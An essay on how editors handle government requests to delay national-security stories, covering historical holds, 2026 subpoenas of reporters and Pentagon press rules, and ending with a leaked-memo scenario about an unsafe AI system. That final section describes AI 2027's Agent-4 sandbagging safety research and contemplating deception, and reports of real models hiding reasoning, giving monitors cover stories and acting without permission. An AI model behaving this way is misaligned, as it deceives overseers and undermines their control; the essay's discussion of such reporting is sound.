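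White House reporters routinely keep secrets about presidential travel. In an interview with Ailsa Chang, *Trump's decoy flight and the role of the White House press corps* (Chang and Keith, 2026), Tamara Keith of NPR recalled helping to plan the coverage of President Joe Biden's secret trip to Kyiv in 2023. Two journalists travelled with Biden, everyone involved swore secrecy, and officials made Keith take off her smartwatch. These arrangements protected the trip while still giving the public an independent account of it. In Ankara, by contrast, the White House did not tell the journalists about the plan and left them on the plane that observers believed was carrying President Trump. Keith also objected that officials continued to mislead the press and the public long after the danger had passed.

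### Other investigations of reporters

Prosecutors had tried similar subpoenas in the spring of 2026, demanding grand jury testimony from Ellen Nakashima, who covers national security for the Post, and from three Wall Street Journal journalists. None of the four testified. Both papers challenged the subpoenas in sealed proceedings, and the government withdrew them before the judge ruled on the Post's request, according to The Spokesman-Review's *DOJ issued subpoenas to force Post, WSJ reporters to testify*.

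On 1 August the Times disclosed another case. Matthew Cole, a freelancer, had received a subpoena in February over a 2025 article about a failed American commando mission in North Korea. Prosecutors wanted his testimony and more than two years of his notes, according to Reuters' *US Justice Department subpoenas New York Times freelancer over North Korea story*.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Reporters Committee statement on subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer*, counted four known attempts within a few months to make reporters name their sources in national security leak cases, compared with three between 2001 and the start of Trump's second term. Any still-sealed attempts would raise the recent figure.

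Prosecutors had more freedom to do this because two protections had failed. The House of Representatives had unanimously passed the PRESS Act, which would have shielded journalists from being forced to identify sources, but the Republican senator Tom Cotton blocked it in the Senate in December 2024, as Kennedy recalls in *Hannah Natanson*. In the spring of 2025 Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, rescinded a Biden administration policy that had largely barred prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak cases. Her memo still required them to exhaust other methods first, and Subramanian held them to that rule.

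The most important ruling since then came on 10 November from the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland. After an unidentified news organisation published an article about a top-secret military operation abroad, the government obtained an order for 18 months of its journalists' LinkedIn records. The journalists had published nearly 1,000 stories in that period, and fewer than 5 per cent seemed related to the leak, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*.

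The three judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, unanimously ordered the lower court to narrow the demand but refused to cancel it. "There is space under law for both," Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote of security and free speech, a line also quoted in Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*. The judges also said that LinkedIn should be able to tell one lawyer vetted by the government about the demand, unless prosecutors could justify keeping it secret. The government can still obtain some of the records, though not the names of every source the journalists contacted.

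### The Pentagon's press rules

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon tried to make journalists get its permission before publishing, instead of consulting with them. According to Bluewin, a Swiss news site, the new rules threatened to take away the passes of journalists who published information about the department without its authorisation. Nearly every major American news organisation refused to accept the 21 pages of rules, and their reporters gave up their passes and desks. The Times sued, and on 20 March 2026 a federal court ruled the restrictions unconstitutional.

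The Pentagon responded within days with revised rules that let reporters move around the building only with an escort. A judge blocked the escort requirement too, but in July the federal appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon enforce it while the case continued. The judges divided two to one, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*. The majority thought the department was likely to win its argument that the rule was not unlawful retaliation. When the court heard the appeal on 16 November, one judge said the department had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing", Dreid (2026) reported in *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*.

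The Pentagon's spokesman says unauthorised disclosures have fallen significantly since the escort rule began. That may well be true, but escorts also discourage useful conversations. A reporter who wants to ask an officer quietly whether a detail would endanger anyone now has a Pentagon employee listening.

### Whether officials and editors can go on talking

Reporters have always taken some risk by consulting the government, as the Sterling case showed. Editors accepted this partly because leak investigations rarely reached reporters, and because officials who asked for a delay usually wanted nothing else. In July 2026 the same official asked for both a delay and the identities of the sources, and the subpoenas followed within days.

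The Justice Department responds that it is pursuing leakers, not the reporters who publish, and that reporters are subject to criminal process like any other citizen. Officials are entitled to investigate a crime, and nobody has shown that the warnings about Venezuela were a pretext. But when a caller won't give a reason, an editor can't easily tell whether the caller is worried about an operation or looking for a suspect. Either way, anything the paper says about its story may help identify the source.

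Still, editors have reasons to consult the government even if they don't like or trust the administration. They don't want to get soldiers killed, and only the government can tell them some of what they need to know. If Semafor's account of the Venezuela raid is correct, officials and two newspapers managed to consult after a year of open hostility and only months after most of the press had left the Pentagon. But that was before the search of Natanson's home and the subpoenas. The only request known in detail from later in the year is the FBI official's, and it failed.

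The talks will therefore probably continue, but with editors giving less notice and fewer details, as the Times and the Guardian did when they feared injunctions. Reporters now have another reason to keep negotiations short, because long ones give investigators more time to look for their sources. Short notice also hurts officials, because an agency that hears about a story an hour before publication may not have time to find the one name that would put somebody in danger.

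Officials have also made genuine warnings harder for editors to believe by using national security as an excuse. In October, Judge Timothy Kelly restored the White House passes of CNN, Politico and MS NOW after Trump had banned them. The administration had belatedly claimed that the three had published information threatening national security, but Kelly found no evidence for this, according to the National Newspaper Association (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Severe Retaliation'* reports that on 2 December Kelly heard the outlets' request to return to the Oval Office and Air Force One as well.

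Lower-ranking officials are the most likely to stop talking. In *Journalists say unprecedented FBI raid on reporter's home will have 'widespread ramifications'*, a Washington reporter told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that longtime sources now refused to talk because they feared for their security clearances. Some of these officials leak secrets, but others help reporters handle them safely, as staff officers did for Seymour Hersh. Someone looking at a reporter's phone records could not distinguish an officer who warned that a detail would get somebody killed from the person who leaked it.

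## What ends a delay, what it costs and who should decide

Nobody keeps a list of the stories that editors delay or trim because a government asks them to. The table compares 18 disputes over publication, most of which are known only because somebody talked about them later.

| Story | Who asked | Reason given | How long the hold or omission lasted | What editors left out | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
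| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Nobody, on the best evidence | Editors' own doubts about the date and the CIA's role | No hold | Imminence of the invasion, the CIA's name | The invasion |
| Glomar Explorer, 1974–75 | CIA director | A second recovery attempt | About a year at one paper, under six weeks for the group | Whole story | Jack Anderson's broadcast |
| UN inspectors' eavesdropping in Iraq, 1998–99 | Officials, including the CIA | Lives of inspectors and agents | Months | Names, equipment, radio frequencies | Rivals closing in; later, agents leaving Iraq |
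| CIA contacts with Massoud, 2000–01 | CIA director | Safety of CIA officers | About a year | Whole story | The September 2001 attacks |
| CIA prison in Thailand, 2002 | CIA and vice president | Not on record | About a year | Whole story | The reporter returned to it after the prison closed |
| Flawed bomb designs for Iran, 2003 | National security adviser and CIA director | Danger to a recruit | Never ran in the paper | Whole story | The reporter's book |
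| Abu Ghraib photographs, 2004 | Pentagon | Hostages and fighting in Iraq | Two weeks | Nothing known | Rivals had the story |
| Warrantless wiretapping, 2004–05 | NSA director, later the president | Terrorists would change their habits | Almost 14 months | Technical details | The reporter's book and new reporting |
| CIA prisons in Eastern Europe, 2005 | CIA and president | Reprisals, lost cooperation | About a week | Countries' names | Campaigners pointed to two countries |
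| Bank records, 2006 | Treasury and others | Bankers would withdraw, terrorists would avoid banks | Two months of talks | Some technical detail | Officials failed to persuade the editors |
| State Department cables, 2010 | State Department | Danger to informants, harm to diplomacy | Nine months | Names, some intelligence programmes | A published password opened the archive |
| Drone base in Saudi Arabia, 2011–13 | CIA | The Saudis might close it | About 18 months | Country's name | The base became central to a story |
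| Al-Qaeda bomb plot, 2012 | White House | Sources and methods | Five days | Nothing known | Talks with officials |
| Verizon order, 2013 | White House, FBI, NSA | No specific harm named | Four hours | Nothing known | The newspaper's deadline |
| Recording of Afghan telephone calls, 2014 | American officials | Violence | About two months | Country's name | WikiLeaks named it |
| Afghan applicants' data, 2023–25 | British defence ministry, then a court | The Taliban would hunt people down | Almost two years | Whole story | The government's own review |
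| Raid on Venezuela, 2026 | Officials, by one account | Danger to troops | A few hours | Whole story | The raid took place |
| Air Force One, 2026 | FBI official | None | No hold | Nothing known | Editors refused |

### What ends a hold

Holds end most often because a rival has the story. Anderson's broadcast ended the Glomar hold overnight, and CBS showed the Abu Ghraib photographs once it knew that other reporters had the story. Books can have the same effect. James Risen's *State of War* revealed the Iran operation, a story the New York Times had decided not to publish, and the prospect of the book's publication made the paper reopen the wiretapping story. Evidence of illegality has not ended any of these holds by itself. Bill Keller gave it as a main reason for publishing the wiretapping story, but his reporters gathered much of that evidence only after Risen's book had led them to resume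 their reporting.

Officials could end a hold by telling the editor that the danger has passed, but they seldom do. The Associated Press had to ask in 2012, when it held a story for five days after learning that the CIA had foiled a plot to bomb an American airliner. According to Roll Call's *Stop Trying to Stop Leaks, Engage the Press Instead* (2013), the AP published only after it had gone back to officials and satisfied itself that no security concerns remained. In *Creaky Leviathan*, Sagar (2013) writes that the AP ran the story although the White House had asked it not to. Both accounts can be true if officials dropped some objections and kept others. Waiting did not earn the AP much goodwill, since the Justice Department then seized its phone records.

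Barton Gellman's reporting on Iraq in the late 1990s is a better model of how a hold can end. He found that Unscom, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons, was eavesdropping on the Iraqis. Officials said that details would put inspectors' lives at risk, so he described the methods in what he later called "mumbo jumbo" and withheld the rest for months. In January 1999 he warned his sources that three other newspapers were pursuing the story, and the Washington Post published an outline. A few months later he learned that the United States had hidden its own listening devices in Unscom's equipment without telling Unscom. The CIA said that it still had secret operatives in Iraq and asked for time to get them out, and the Post waited before publishing. Gellman, whose lecture Siegal quotes, conceded that the story may have stopped a productive intelligence operation, but he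 still thought that publishing was right on balance.

### Reasons that never expire

A delay protects people only if the danger will be smaller when it ends. The CIA's operatives could leave Iraq, and the soldiers on the 2001 raid into Afghanistan could fly home. But many of the reasons officials give for delay have no end point. If reading about warrantless wiretapping would have made terrorists more careful in 2004, it would have done so in 2005 or 2010 as well. An editor who accepts such a reason has in practice killed the story, unless something unrelated reopens the question. Mr Justice Chamberlain saw the same difficulty in the Afghan data case, where secrecy would only have postponed the danger to most of the people on the list.

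Holds also last when nobody is working on the story and no competitor has it, as with the wiretapping story for most of 2005. When several papers hold the same story, each editor's silence may reassure the others. A fact omitted from an article can stay unpublished longer than a held story, because articles can usually do without it.

### Massoud and the year before the attacks

George Tenet asked Risen to hold his story about CIA officers visiting Ahmed Shah Massoud, the Afghan rebel commander, warning that it would endanger the officers. The warning was specific, and easy to believe because the Taliban, who ruled most of the country, were protecting Osama bin Laden. But most of that danger ended when the officers left, which gave the delay an end point. Risen could have asked Tenet to tell him when they were out, but he mentions no such condition in The Intercept.

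Risen later wondered whether publishing sooner would have made the CIA pursue bin Laden harder. That would have depended on a long series of uncertain events, and we can't know whether it would have prevented the attacks. There is some evidence, though, that Tenet himself wanted more public alarm. Thomas Curley, then the publisher of USA Today, recalled that two months before the attacks Tenet told him emphatically to expect several strikes on American interests before October, probably abroad. The newspaper could not get another official to confirm the warning or anyone to repeat it on the record. Curley later thought Tenet had been frustrated that nobody shared his alarm. Tenet did not answer Siegal's request to confirm the conversation. If Curley remembered it correctly, the CIA director was trying to interest editors in a threat less than a year after persuading a reporter not to publish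 a story about it.

### The Abu Ghraib photographs

In February 2004 a source told Dana Roberson, an associate producer at CBS News, about photographs of American military police humiliating naked prisoners at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Somebody later sent her the pictures anonymously. In Nieman Reports' *CBS Lets the Pentagon Taint Its News Process*, Stephen Berry, a journalism professor, reconstructed what happened next. CBS intended to broadcast on 14 April, and several days before that it asked the Pentagon for its response. The day before the planned broadcast, with cameras already set up to interview a lieutenant colonel, the Pentagon asked for a delay. It cited the fighting and the danger to hostages, and wanted time to find a more senior officer. Jeff Fager, the programme's executive producer, agreed.

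A week later General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned the presenter, Dan Rather, and Fager agreed to wait again. CBS broadcast the report on 28 April. The Associated Press's *CBS delayed airing of abuse* reported that The New Yorker was preparing its own detailed account at the time. Rather told viewers about the Pentagon's request.

Myers was not trying to keep the abuse itself secret. *Rumsfeld Accepts Responsibility for Abu Ghraib* (Garamone, 2004) reports that he told senators the story was already public, since the army had announced the allegations in January, but that the pictures would inflame an already tense situation and endanger troops and hostages. He was probably right that pictures would have a much stronger effect than an announcement, but they would have had that effect whenever CBS showed them.

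The first week's delay helped CBS because it ended with a brigadier general answering questions on camera. Roberson thought a general would make the report more credible, though she worried that the same thing could happen every week. The second delay is harder to defend. Berry pointed out that Myers had offered no new argument, only his rank, and that insurgents were still holding hostages well into the summer. David Martin, the CBS correspondent, told Siegal that the first decision was easy but each week was harder, because the Pentagon's concerns "just weren't going to change". Martin had been thinking of a captured American soldier whose captors were threatening him on television, and who was still missing in February 2007.

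Fager said he was haunted by the idea of refusing Myers and then hearing that a soldier had been found dead with one of the photographs around his neck. It is hard to blame him. The delay lasted only two weeks, and Berry himself found no obvious harm from it. His better objection was that CBS had let officials choose the timing of a story about their own failures, which gave them time to prepare their response.

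### The drone base in Saudi Arabia

On 26 July 2011 the Times of London reported that the CIA had set up a secret drone base in Saudi Arabia. The same day the Washington Post mentioned a desert airstrip for drones that would fly over Yemen, but it left out the country at the administration's request. The Associated Press had known the location since June and also withheld it. HuffPost found that Fox News and the Boston Herald mentioned Saudi Arabia that autumn, but the New York Times, the Post and the AP did not name it until 5 February 2013. Dean Baquet of the New York Times later recalled that every other outlet had named the country the day after the drone strike on Anwar al-Awlaki in 2011, but at least the Post and the AP had not.

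Officials therefore spent 18 months asking American editors to withhold a fact that a British newspaper had already published. Earlier in 2011, they had asked American papers to conceal that Raymond Davis, an American who had shot two men in Pakistan, worked for the CIA, but they dropped the request as soon as the Guardian reported it. Baquet thought they persisted over the base because the story would get more attention and more credence in the New York Times or the Post. This is a reasonable argument if the danger was Saudi public anger, which depends on how many people hear the news and believe it.

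But that danger was political. Baquet told Margaret Sullivan, the paper's public editor, that the CIA feared the Saudis would close the base because their citizens would be upset. The AP gave a different reason in a statement quoted by MPR News' *You can’t spell ‘secret’ without ‘A’ ‘P’* (2013), saying that naming the location would make the base a target for extremists and put people there in direct danger. Officials may have made both arguments to everyone or given each editor the one he was more likely to accept, and an editor who knows only what officials told him can't tell which they did.

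The hold ended because President Barack Obama had chosen John Brennan, the architect of the drone programme, to run the CIA. The base had been a "footnote" in earlier articles, Baquet said in The New York Times' *The Times Was Right to Report at Last* (2013), but it was central to an article about Brennan. A month earlier, Baquet had agreed to keep omitting it. This time a reporter told officials that the paper would name the country and that they could call Baquet to discuss it, but they did not. "We don't ask for permission," he told Sullivan. The Post heard that a competitor was about to publish and named the country the same night. In a note quoted by The Washington Times (2013), it said that this ended an "informal arrangement" among several news organisations. The AP followed, explaining that its security concerns no longer applied once the location was public.

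By the AP's reasoning, its concerns should have lapsed in July 2011. Over the next 18 months, Americans debated drone killings, including that of an American citizen, while their leading newspapers did not name a government that was helping. One reader complained to Sullivan that the location added nothing to the article. Sullivan answered that the government had been too secretive about the whole programme, and that if the omission had ever been appropriate, it no longer was.

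### The cases nobody sees

These cases are a biased sample, because the public hears about a killed story only if somebody involved decides to talk, which can take decades. In 1954 the CIA director, Allen Dulles, asked the publisher of the New York Times to keep a correspondent out of Guatemala just before a coup in which the CIA was involved, and the publisher agreed. The Times told its readers about this in 1997, according to an article by FAIR, a group that criticises the American press, that Common Dreams reprinted. Keller and Baquet have mentioned other stories that they withheld, including the contents of computer drives that Los Angeles Times reporters bought at an Afghan bazaar, but only in a sentence or two, which is too little for outsiders to judge whether those were good decisions.

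Bad decisions to kill a story are also probably more likely to become public than good ones. Suppose that editors kill 50 stories, 40 for good reasons and 10 for bad ones. Angry reporters eventually reveal half of the bad decisions, but only one in 20 of the good ones comes out, because nobody has a grievance and the secret still matters. The public then knows of five bad decisions and two good ones, and concludes that editors usually give in too easily, even though they were right four times out of five. These numbers are invented, but an error in this direction is plausible. Five of the 18 stories in the table were Risen's, and he has been unusually willing to describe his quarrels with his editors.

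The bias can also run the other way, because editors who defend the system choose flattering examples. But Robert Kaiser, a former managing editor of the Post, wrote that the press had "helped the government keep secrets more often than we should have", according to Greenway.

Harm is just as hard to observe. If a hold saves an agent's life, nobody can show that he would otherwise have died. If publication does damage, the damage may be a phone call that a terrorist never makes. Officials could describe particular cases, but doing so might cause more harm, and Sagar thinks such damage is usually better kept secret. Officials are not always more forthcoming in private. At the Wye River meeting in 2006, they complained bitterly about leaks. Curley, by then head of the AP, reported afterward that they had given no convincing specifics, though the AP was willing to hear them.

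Given this uncertainty, the claim that leaks do terrible damage and the claim that they do almost none both go well beyond the evidence. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, accuses Sagar of overestimating the damage. Shafer may be right, but the failure to find victims is weaker evidence when most of the relevant files are closed.

### Officials, editors and the voters

Robert Deitz of the CIA complained that editors are neither elected nor trained to weigh secrets. He also wanted them to give more credit to the heads of the intelligence agencies, who he said were not corrupt politicians protecting their careers. Michael Hayden accepted that a free press has power, but was not convinced that it always took enough care. Sagar makes the argument most carefully in *Secrets and Leaks*, his book on state secrecy, which Manosevitz reviewed in a CIA journal. He argues that the people who leak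 and publish secrets are "neither elected by the people nor appointed by their representatives", so nobody can assume that they act for the public. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) added that officials can wreck their careers by mishandling a secret document, while reporters have little to lose. Reporters have more to lose now, after the searches and subpoenas of 2026.

Voters can't hold officials to account for decisions they don't know about. In 2004 Americans re-elected a president without knowing that he had authorised wiretapping without warrants. Officials are also poor judges of what needs to be secret, even when they are honest. Nelson describes how Steven Garfinkel, a young government lawyer who later ran the office that oversees classification, was told in the 1970s to review a stadium-sized room of classified papers from the Second World War. He looked through a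 couple of boxes of old procurement records and declassified the entire room. Leslie Gelb, who directed the Pentagon Papers project, once believed passionately that publishing the study would make it harder to negotiate with North Vietnam. He told Greenway that he had changed his mind, and that his judgement had suffered because the project was "my baby".

Officials also disclose secrets when it suits them. David Pozen, a law professor, argued in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that this explains why the government so rarely punishes leakers. As Sagar summarises the argument, senior officials "plant" some secrets with reporters and let out others with partial approval, which Pozen calls "pleaks". If prosecutors punished every unauthorised leak, anyone could work out that the unpunished stories came from senior officials. So officials tolerate unauthorised leaks to keep the origin of their own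 disclosures unclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks* quotes his conclusion that powerful people in government share an interest in a culture that is permissive about leaks. One of his examples is the drone programme. Unnamed officials described it to the press, shaping opinion without formally admitting that it existed. In the same period, the CIA was asking newspapers not to say where some of the drones were based.

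Sagar doubts that the tolerance is deliberate, because informed observers can usually guess who planted a story by asking who benefits. He thinks the government is mostly constrained. The press and civil liberties groups make any crackdown painful, and routine subpoenas would send leakers to publishers abroad, as happened with Edward Snowden. Prosecutors therefore have reason to hold back and hope that American editors will show some responsibility. If he is right, consultation before publication depends on prosecutors' restraint, and the subpoenas of 2026 put that consultation at risk. Pozen's theory implies that the subpoenas will instead make it harder for officials to use the press for their own purposes. It is too early to tell which of them is closer to the truth.

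Keller and Benjamin Bradlee didn't claim that editors are especially good at judging danger. Keller said his job was to tell readers what they needed to know to judge the government themselves, not to say whether warrantless eavesdropping was a legitimate tool. The constitutional argument behind this view comes from Alexander Bickel, the legal scholar who represented the Times in the Pentagon Papers case. McCraw and Gikow (2013) explain in *The End to an Unspoken Bargain* that Bickel called the American arrangement a "disorderly situation". A government that could both withhold information and censor the press would have too much power, and one that could do neither would have too little privacy to make decisions. So the government may keep its secrets if it can, and the press may publish what it finds.

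John Deutch, a former CIA director, went further than most editors do. He told Greenway that journalists should find out as much as they can and publish it as soon as they can, because anything else conflicts with their purpose. Under that rule, keeping a secret would be entirely the government's job. But following the rule would have meant publishing the names of the inspectors in Iraq, which no editor in these cases would have done.

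The weak point in the editors' position is that they ask for the same trust they refuse to give officials. An editor who holds a story decides in secret, on secret evidence, and Keller declined to answer his public editor's 28 questions about the wiretapping delay. Editors can partly meet this objection by telling readers about each agreement when the story runs, as the Post did with the prisons and Rather did with the photographs, but this doesn't help with stories that never run.

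Sagar suggests judging each disclosure by what it reveals. In his view, we should celebrate a leak that exposes serious legal or moral wrongdoing, and criticise or even punish one that does not. This standard fits some cases well. It supports publishing the wiretapping story but not the bank records story, which is roughly why Byron Calame changed his mind about the latter. But an editor has to decide before knowing all the facts. In October 2004 Keller did not yet know how many government lawyers thought parts of the wiretapping programme were illegal, and by Sagar's standard he could have defended holding the story for as long as he failed to find out.

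### Whether editors give in too easily

Risen writes that the Bush administration asked the press to kill stories so often after September 2001 that he became convinced it was using national security to suppress stories that were only embarrassing. FAIR thinks that deals to withhold stories are more common than anyone knows, and quotes Katharine Graham telling CIA officials in 1988 that there were things the public did not need to know and shouldn't. Jack Lule, a journalism professor, called the press's silence about the Saudi base "shameful".

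A senior CIA official once told Risen that he judged a proposed covert operation by asking how it would look on the front page of the New York Times. The critics' best argument is that officials who expect the Times to hold the story have less reason to ask, whether or not any particular hold was wrong. Each hold also sets a precedent, and a critic of CBS warned that the next delay could be four weeks.

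On the other side, critics mostly know about the holds that went badly, for the reasons above. Editors can also be timid without pressure from officials. In 2004 CBS postponed until after the election a report on the forged documents behind the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, because the network itself thought it inappropriate to air the report so close to the vote. If newspapers stopped consulting officials, editors would still make such decisions, and they would lose their best chance of learning that a detail could kill someone.

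Reporters can also be wrong to hurry. In 1999 Risen reported on the government's suspicion that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, was spying for China. The espionage case collapsed, and the Times published a note saying that it should have examined the weaknesses in the case more closely. Risen accepts the criticism, and the lesson he drew was to trust the government less. That is fair, since the Times had adopted the investigators' alarm, but a more sceptical editor would also have helped.

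### A judge, an adviser or a new law

Philip Heymann, a Harvard law professor and former deputy attorney general, suggested to Greenway that in difficult cases the two sides could put the question to a third party, perhaps a judge. Neither an official protecting a programme nor an editor with a scoop is neutral, and a judge can demand evidence that officials would never show a newspaper. In the Afghan data case, Chamberlain had a ministry witness questioned in detail and found weaknesses no editor could have.

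A binding decision by the judge, however, would be a prior restraint, which the Supreme Court has made almost impossible to justify. Keller also insisted that editors could not surrender such decisions to the government. Sagar adds that judges are badly placed to assess the damage from a disclosure, and that making them weigh its harms and benefits would politicise the courts. The Afghan case partly supports him, because the British courts deferred to the government's alarming assessment in 2024 and then to its reassuring one in 2025. That case also took almost two years, whereas a court would have had about two hours on the night of the Venezuela raid.

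An adviser without the power to stop publication would avoid most of these problems. Britain's DSMA secretary already does this work, and the Guardian came to trust him largely because he could not block a story or pass it around the government. For an American version to work, officials would have to share their real reasons with someone they don't control. Editors would also have to trust the adviser not to help the FBI find their sources, which would be unwise in 2026.

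*Outlawing Leaks* instead considers a statute that would define when leaking a secret, or publishing a leaked one, is a crime. It argues that the Pentagon Papers case created a balance in which the government could try to prevent leaks but could not prevent publication, and that recent developments have undermined this balance. Such a statute would have to settle which information deserves protection, how much the leaker's intent matters, and whether people entrusted with secrets should face stricter rules than outsiders. The bill that President Bill Clinton vetoed in 2000 applied only to present and former officials, but it covered all classified information, however harmless, regardless of the leaker's intent. A more careful law could protect an official who exposes a crime and a newspaper that prints his account, but editors would still need to ask knowledgeable officials whether a particular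 detail is dangerous.

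## A leaked warning about an unsafe AI system

Suppose a newspaper obtains a memo in which researchers at an AI company write that their most powerful system may be deceiving them. No editor is publicly known to have had to decide whether to publish such a memo, so any account of how the talks would go is inferred from the earlier cases. Unlike a classified document, the memo would contain a company's secret, and the government might not know about it.

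### The leak in *AI 2027*

The best-known version of this situation is fictional and comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. In September 2027, an invented American company called OpenBrain is relying on Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human, to develop the next system. The company then finds two warning signs. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose and the noise had interfered. Probes, which are tools that look for particular ideas in a system's internal activity, also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to.

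Either finding alone could be a quirk, but together they worry the researchers, who circulate a memo. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, which runs a story headlined "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article covers the warning signs and test results showing that the system could help make biological weapons and do most white-collar jobs. The scenario doesn't describe the Times calling the company or the White House before publishing, or anyone asking it to wait. This is probably the scenario's least realistic moment, because the administration has been wiretapping OpenBrain's employees to catch spies and would surely have tried to stop the article if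 it had heard about it.

In *AI 2027*, after the story is published, Congress subpoenas officials, executives and safety researchers, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company to oversee it. The researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. The leak has brought the question to people who could stop the system, but their decision differs between the scenario's two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system, and the company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. In the "slowdown" ending, as summarised in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones its developers intended, and shuts it down.

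The researchers in the story are right about Agent-4, but the headline goes further than their memo. Agent-4 has not tried to escape, and the probes are prone to false alarms. An editor who spoke to the company would have heard both points.

### What reporters learned in 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that two leading AI developers had internal models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. She had more than two dozen sources, some of whom said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading "cover story". Some sources wanted to reserve such models for internal use, and others thought companies should stop training new ones. Both companies replied on the record. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could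 slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Politicians reacted quickly. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Democratic congressman Greg Casar as saying Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year.

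Two months earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview for the article, reprinted by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The company had good reason to be open, since the story showed it being careful. It would probably say much less about a memo on a system it was still using.

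The case most like a negotiation over secrets involved an evaluator rather than a newspaper. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the results. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

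Fortune came closest to an ordinary consultation. In March 2026 it found that Anthropic had left unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model. Fortune (2026) reports that the company closed off the data store after the magazine told it about the leak, and blamed "human error". Quartz adds that two outside security researchers separately assessed the documents at Fortune's request. Contacting Anthropic first gave the company time to fix the fault, and its statement confirmed that the drafts were real. Fortune's story is dated the same day it contacted the company.

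No news organisation appears to have said publicly that it delayed or trimmed an AI story because officials or a company asked. That is only weak evidence that none has done so, because such agreements tend to become public years later, if at all.

### Whom to call

The newspaper would have to call the company, because only the company can say for certain whether the memo is genuine and what happened after researchers circulated it. The reporter should ask whether the system is still running, what it can access, and whether the company has told the government. The reporter should also ask whether the memo describes the company's main system or a model that safety researchers trained to misbehave on purpose, which they sometimes do to find out whether their tests would catch it. *AI 2027* calls such models "model organisms". Mistaking one for the main system would make the whole story wrong.

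The newspaper should usually call the government as well as the company. In the earlier cases, the officials who took the call were generally running the secret programme. Here they might be learning of a danger for the first time, and could act on it before publication. The New York Times's inquiries about bank records seem to have had a similar effect in 2006, when they prompted the administration to brief Congress more fully. Officials can also judge some things that the company cannot, such as what a foreign intelligence service already knows.

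The American government already deals directly with these companies over unreleased models. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 and give access only to approved American organisations, according to a report by The Information that Kommersant summarised in Russian in *Белый дом попросил OpenAI отложить релиз новой ИИ-модели*. Shortly before, the administration had required Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

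But the government is not a neutral adviser, since it may depend on the system or want the country's companies to stay ahead of China. *AI #172*, a June 2026 newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions that the government had told CAISI, its AI testing body, to stop publishing evaluations. If that is right, some officials would rather keep test results private whatever the results are. The reporter should talk to the company and the government separately and compare their answers, since they may give different reasons for wanting a delay.

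The calls would put the source at risk, perhaps at greater risk than in a government leak. A company can check who opened a file on its own system without a judge's approval, and it can give different employees slightly different versions of a document. The reporter should describe the findings rather than read sentences aloud. The Sterling case showed how a date alone could help prosecutors.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could probably read staff messages about a call from the Times. A newspaper that takes the memo seriously should therefore take two precautions that no earlier case required. It should ask to speak to a few people in person, and it should not use the company's own AI products to summarise the document. Both take little effort, even if they may seem excessive.

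### Requests to expect

Some requests would closely resemble ones that editors have granted. The memo might describe how the system answered questions about biological weapons, or how it got past a security control. In 2002 Barton Gellman reported that a ring of nuclear sensors around Washington did not work, but agreed to explain why only in very general terms. An editor could likewise report that a safeguard had failed and leave out how to defeat it.

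The company could also argue that publishing a description of a test would help later systems pass it, since developers train AI models on large amounts of text, including news articles. Editors have not had to consider this risk before. The argument is strong if the test is new and secret, but much weaker if researchers have already published the method, as they have with some kinds of probe. Britain's notices to editors similarly do not cover information that is already widely available.

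Officials would probably warn that a rival state would learn about the system. They would have a strong case for omitting its design and training methods, which a competitor could copy and readers do not need, but a weaker case for hiding its existence. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have already reported the plans for Agent-4, so the American public is among the last to hear of it. An editor should ask what a rival would do differently after reading the article. It might learn that the American lead depends on a system the company does not trust, and then race harder or worry about its own systems. In the scenario, China joins the calls for a pause.

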